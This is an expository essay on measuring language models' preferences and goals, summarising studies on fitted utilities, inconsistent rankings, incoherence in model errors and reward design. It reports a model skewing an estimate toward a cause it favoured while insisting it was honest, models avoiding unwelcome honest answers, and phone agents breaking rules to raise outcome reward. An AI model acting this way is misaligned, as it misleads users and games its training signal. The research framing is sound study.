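If an observer knows both that a policy is optimal and what the reward is, the policy gives definite information about the world. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, prove exactly how much. Suppose an environment has n states and m actions, and the observer starts with no idea where each action leads, so that all possible transition probabilities are equally likely. Learning which deterministic policy is optimal then provides

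log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits

of information about the environment. Rewards may depend only on states and must not all be equal. The result holds for discounted reward, for long-run averages and, with a minor condition, for totals over a fixed number of steps.

The proof relies on symmetry. If one policy is optimal in an environment, swapping the effects of its actions with those of another policy's actions wherever the two differ makes the second policy optimal. Each of the mⁿ policies is therefore optimal in an equal share of environments, and exact ties are too rare to affect the shares. Learning which policy is optimal narrows the possible environments to 1/mⁿ of the total.

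With two states and two actions, the optimal policy gives 2 bits of information about the environment. If the reward is for being in state A, the policy shows which action in each state is more likely to lead to A. With ten states and four actions, the policy gives 20 bits, which is little compared with the 360 independent probabilities needed to describe the environment. Harwood and colleagues leave suboptimal policies and policies with memory or randomness for later work.

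We can't use the theorem to identify an agent from a single policy, because it rules out no policy. A machine whose lever is stuck, so that it always goes left, would be optimal in a quarter of the two-state environments. But it goes left in all of them, so its behaviour carries no information about which one it is in. A machine that is optimal in nearly every environment has to change its policy to suit each one, so it must get 2 bits of information about the environment from its designer, its training or its own experience.

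## What measurements of trained AI models add

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, is easy to test in new circumstances because an experimenter only has to type a different question. If the experimenter also fixes the list of outcomes in advance, a utility function can fail to fit the answers, a test that a representation theorem alone can't provide. 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and a utility function has to account for the choice in every pair with only one or two numbers per outcome. If the choices are circular, or depend on what else is on offer, numbers that fit some of them will fail to predict others.

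### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment on 23 language models in *Utility Engineering*. They showed a model two outcomes, asked which it would prefer, and made it answer only "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

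Language models don't always give the same answer twice, so the fit has to allow for some randomness. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the model should choose x over y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is better by 1 on average and both variances are ½, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

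Models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge came closer to having a utility function. Utilities fitted to some of their choices predicted more of the choices that the researchers had held back. Circular choices among three outcomes fell below 1% in the largest models, whereas random answers would produce them 25% of the time. In higher-scoring models, the utility of a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its prizes.

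The lottery result is more surprising than it looks. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used gambles to measure how far apart two outcomes are. Here the distances come from how reliably a model picks one outcome over another, and the axioms don't require the two measures to agree.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models, and find some of the values alarming. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the researchers never asked it to state a ratio.

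### What averaging can hide

The utilities might depend on how the experimenter words the questions. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them and relabelled the options. The utilities hardly changed, but the researchers ran these checks on only two models, GPT-4o and a smaller version of it.

The order of the options is a bigger problem. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" regardless of which outcome was labeled "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues read this as a way of expressing indifference when the question doesn't offer that option. They average over both orders, which turns "always A" into an even split. The utilities then predict held-out choices better.

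But averaging can also create a ranking that neither order contains. Suppose a model chooses among A, B and C with these probabilities:

| Choice | Options in one order | Options in the other order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B over C | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| A over C | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In the first order, the model usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the second, it usually prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. The averages rank A first, B second and C third.

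In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) described violations of seven moral principles to five models, including GPT-5.2, and asked which of each pair was worse. Each model judged six sets of examples with the options in both orders, giving 60 sets of choices in total. In 36 of the 60, the model's more likely answers fitted a single ranking, but in only 8 of those did the model give each of these answers at least 90% of the time. Reversing the options changed the result in 26 of 30 comparisons. When they averaged each model's answers over all the example sets and both orders, they found a ranking for four of the five models, and the four rankings were nearly the same. For three of these four models, however, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from single sets.

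These results are less damaging than they seem. Seven principles make 21 pairs, and random answers to 21 pairs would form a ranking about once in 400 tries, so 36 out of 60 is far more than chance would produce. However, a habit of picking the first option can also produce a ranking if the experimenter lists the principles in the same order in every pair. The test is also strict. If each answer independently had a 94% chance of agreeing with a given ranking, all 21 would agree less than a third of the time. A utility function can therefore predict single choices well even when most complete sets of choices contain a contradiction. Wasson and colleagues also used the models' first answers, before any reasoning, and models that reason first may answer differently.

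Wording and order don't explain all the inconsistency. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven models compare jokes, potential victims of a car accident, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. Even with the wording and order fixed, the choices were too inconsistent, by their test, to be noise around a single ranking. One model would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete. They suggest that a model mixes several consistent rankings, which can produce cycles just as a group's votes can when each voter is consistent. Such a mixture often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did.

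Their test assumes that every option is equally noisy, which the formula above does not. Suppose a model always chooses £100 over £90, and chooses a mystery prize over £100 51% of the time. Under equal noise, it would have to choose the mystery prize over £90 every time. Under unequal noise, it might do so only 54% of the time, because the mystery prize's value varies so much. Unequal noise can't produce a circle like the one with the athlete, though, so some of the evidence against a single ranking remains. That evidence may not be about values, because some models also seemed to mix three or four rankings of half-lives, where there is a correct answer and the likely cause is ignorance.

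### From answers to actions

To see whether models act on their utilities, Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Critics objected that such questions are another way of asking for preferences, and someone who answers consistently may still never act on those answers.

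Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do better work for outcomes they prefer. They fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Then they asked each model to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations, and told it that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the higher-ranked one 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The models could have done better work, because what they wrote when plainly told to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons.

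The experiment shows that these preferences don't work as incentives, at least when the payoff is a promise in a prompt, but they may still affect behaviour. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. Most models' estimates moved towards that side, even though nobody had asked the models what they preferred. In one case, where the good cause would get the money if the estimate was below 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 36 million while insisting that it was being honest. The biases were often small, and some of the tasks were artificial.

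A preference may show up more easily in a judgement that could go either way than in extra effort. People can care who wins a bet without writing a better essay because of it. That can't be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues also found in an exploratory test that models worked harder at a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models do the tasks they chose, so their choices had consequences. When the tasks were questions to answer, more capable models made fewer circular choices (a correlation of −0.67, or −0.60 without the models that strongly favoured options in one position). For professional tasks, the correlation without such models was only −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues think the full results are more informative, since a model that contradicts itself because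 of the order of the options has still contradicted itself. That seems right for judging whether someone could exploit the model, because a person trading with it can choose the order, but it is less clear for judging what the model values.

An observer also needs less information about a new setting to predict a more capable model's behaviour there, according to *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026). But consistency in one respect doesn't guarantee consistency in another. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had six models estimate what a described person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels. If someone would pay £300 for one flight and £250 for another, they should accept £50 to swap the first for the second. The models' estimates broke rules like this by large amounts. These were judgements about another person's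 preferences, so they are weak evidence about the models' own.

It is also unclear whose preferences the experiments measure. A model can play many characters, and *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) points out that the preferences may belong to the one it is playing. The paper reports a pattern of internal activity that predicts which tasks a model will choose. Strengthening this pattern while the model played an evil character made the model more evil, which suggests that it tracks what the current character favours.

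*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares a language model's moves on a grid with the best possible ones and, unlike the goal-directedness score based only on prediction, also looks inside the model for a map and a plan. The researchers could decode a rough map that included the model's position and the goal, and the model's moves broadly matched it. This is better evidence of a goal than good moves alone, though the experimenters had given the model the goal.

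### Mistakes that vary and mistakes that repeat

If an AI system consistently pursued the wrong goal, its mistakes should point the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, some of them at Anthropic, measured how often this is so. They split a model's error on a task into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. They define incoherence as variance divided by error. Suppose a robot should stop exactly at its charger:

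| Where the robot stops | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 metres too far | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 metres short or 3 metres too far, equally often | 0 | 9 | 100% |
| 2 or 4 metres too far, equally often | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| At the charger or 2 metres too far, equally often | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The last two rows could describe the same robot before and after an improvement. Its error falls from 10 to 2 and its variance stays the same, but its incoherence rises from 10% to 50%.

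Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, generally giving each at least 30 attempts at every task. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Among attempts at the same task, the longer ones were also more incoherent, though about as accurate, so the pattern isn't only due to harder tasks taking longer.

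The results for model size were mixed. Within one family of models, larger ones were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose, but the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. Averaging several answers reduced variance, but a system can't use this method for actions it can't undo.

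This kind of incoherence is different from breaking the utility axioms. Someone who pays to swap pizza toppings in the same circle every day breaks transitivity, but their behaviour has no variance. The robot in the second row varies in where it stops, but it could still be maximising expected utility perfectly if it assigns equal utility to the two stopping places.

Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to fail more often through something like industrial accidents than through steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics replied that the word "coherence" covers several things. Their paper includes a survey in which people judged more intelligent beings and organisations to be less coherent, but a thermostat may look more coherent than a large company only because its aim is simpler. A person has more conflicting projects than a worm but is far better at changing the world. Critics also argued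 that AI companies are trying to build systems that can carry out long tasks, which requires the kind of coherence that matters for risk.

The measurements support a claim about how these models fail at tasks with a known right answer. The forecast about wrong goals goes well beyond that evidence, because in most of the tasks the models had nothing to pursue other than the right answer. Hägele and colleagues partly concede this. They divide bias into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks, but worry that where it isn't, it will come to dominate as models improve.

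### What a score for a whole episode can state

The limits on Markov reward apply only in part to language models, though their training objective is often a reward. A language model reads the conversation so far, including its own earlier actions, each time it chooses what to do next, so its state contains its history, up to the amount of text it can take in. Developers also often give one score for a whole episode. A grader that reads the full record can give 1 to an agent that stayed on one side of the road and 0 to one that switched, which no Markov reward in the two-state cycle can do.

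A score for one episode can't express a preference about how behaviour varies across episodes. Betley and colleagues asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities for a user, and most models favoured the activities they had rated more highly. Either choice is acceptable alone, so a grader that sees only one conversation has no reason to penalise it. Betley and colleagues suggest that this makes such bias hard to remove with reinforcement learning.

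A stricter limit appears when the grader looks only at the result. Suppose an AI agent books appointments by phone. It should call during business hours and shouldn't keep ringing someone who doesn't answer. A reward of 1 for a booking and 0 otherwise gives the same score whether the agent followed these rules or not. If the agent succeeds 70% of the time when it follows the rules and 90% when it ignores them, ignoring them earns a higher average reward.

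In practice, agents trained on outcomes alone broke constraints of this kind in nearly every episode. Training with both a reward for success and a penalty for violations kept success high and brought violations close to zero. In the example, any penalty above 0.2 for an episode with a violation would be enough, since 0.9 − 0.2 is 0.7. A penalty alone would backfire, because the agent could avoid all violations by never calling anyone.

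The penalty can also help an agent learn from failure. A common training method compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If four attempts all fail, they all score 0 and the agent learns nothing from them. If two of them also called at midnight and lost 0.3 each, the average is −0.15, and training favours the two that didn't call.

So the limit comes from what the grader reads, as in the earlier argument about whether the final state includes a camera's log. Call times are easy to log and check, but it is much harder to check whether the agent misled the person on the phone. If the developer can't detect that, they can't reliably penalise it.

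### What a trained model may come to want

Training with a reward that can't express a preference can still produce a system that has that preference. The phone agent's reward is the same for polite and rude bookings, but the agent may have picked up a firm preference for politeness from the text it was trained on earlier. Mazeika and colleagues likewise warn against confusing the reward used in training with the model's own values.

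Wang and colleagues give some evidence of a gap between training objectives and models' preferences. When offered a shorter or longer version of the same task, models chose the shorter one more often if the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than if it was creative. This tendency was stronger in more capable models. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't want to hear. Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives don't easily explain these preferences, since developers often reward models for doing tedious work. But they couldn't compare the models with versions from before the later stages of training, so they don't know where the preferences came from. Training may have rewarded something related that nobody noticed.

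The two-state cycle shows why the limits on reward don't apply to goals. Suppose a developer gives a reward of 1 for going left in A and for going right in B, which makes LR the single best policy. Training produces two systems that both follow LR. One has the goal of taking the actions that earned reward, while the other has the goal of choosing a different side in each state, the "exclusive or" task that no Markov reward can express here. They behave identically until someone blocks the left side in A. Both then have to go right in A, but in B the first system still goes right while the second switches to left.
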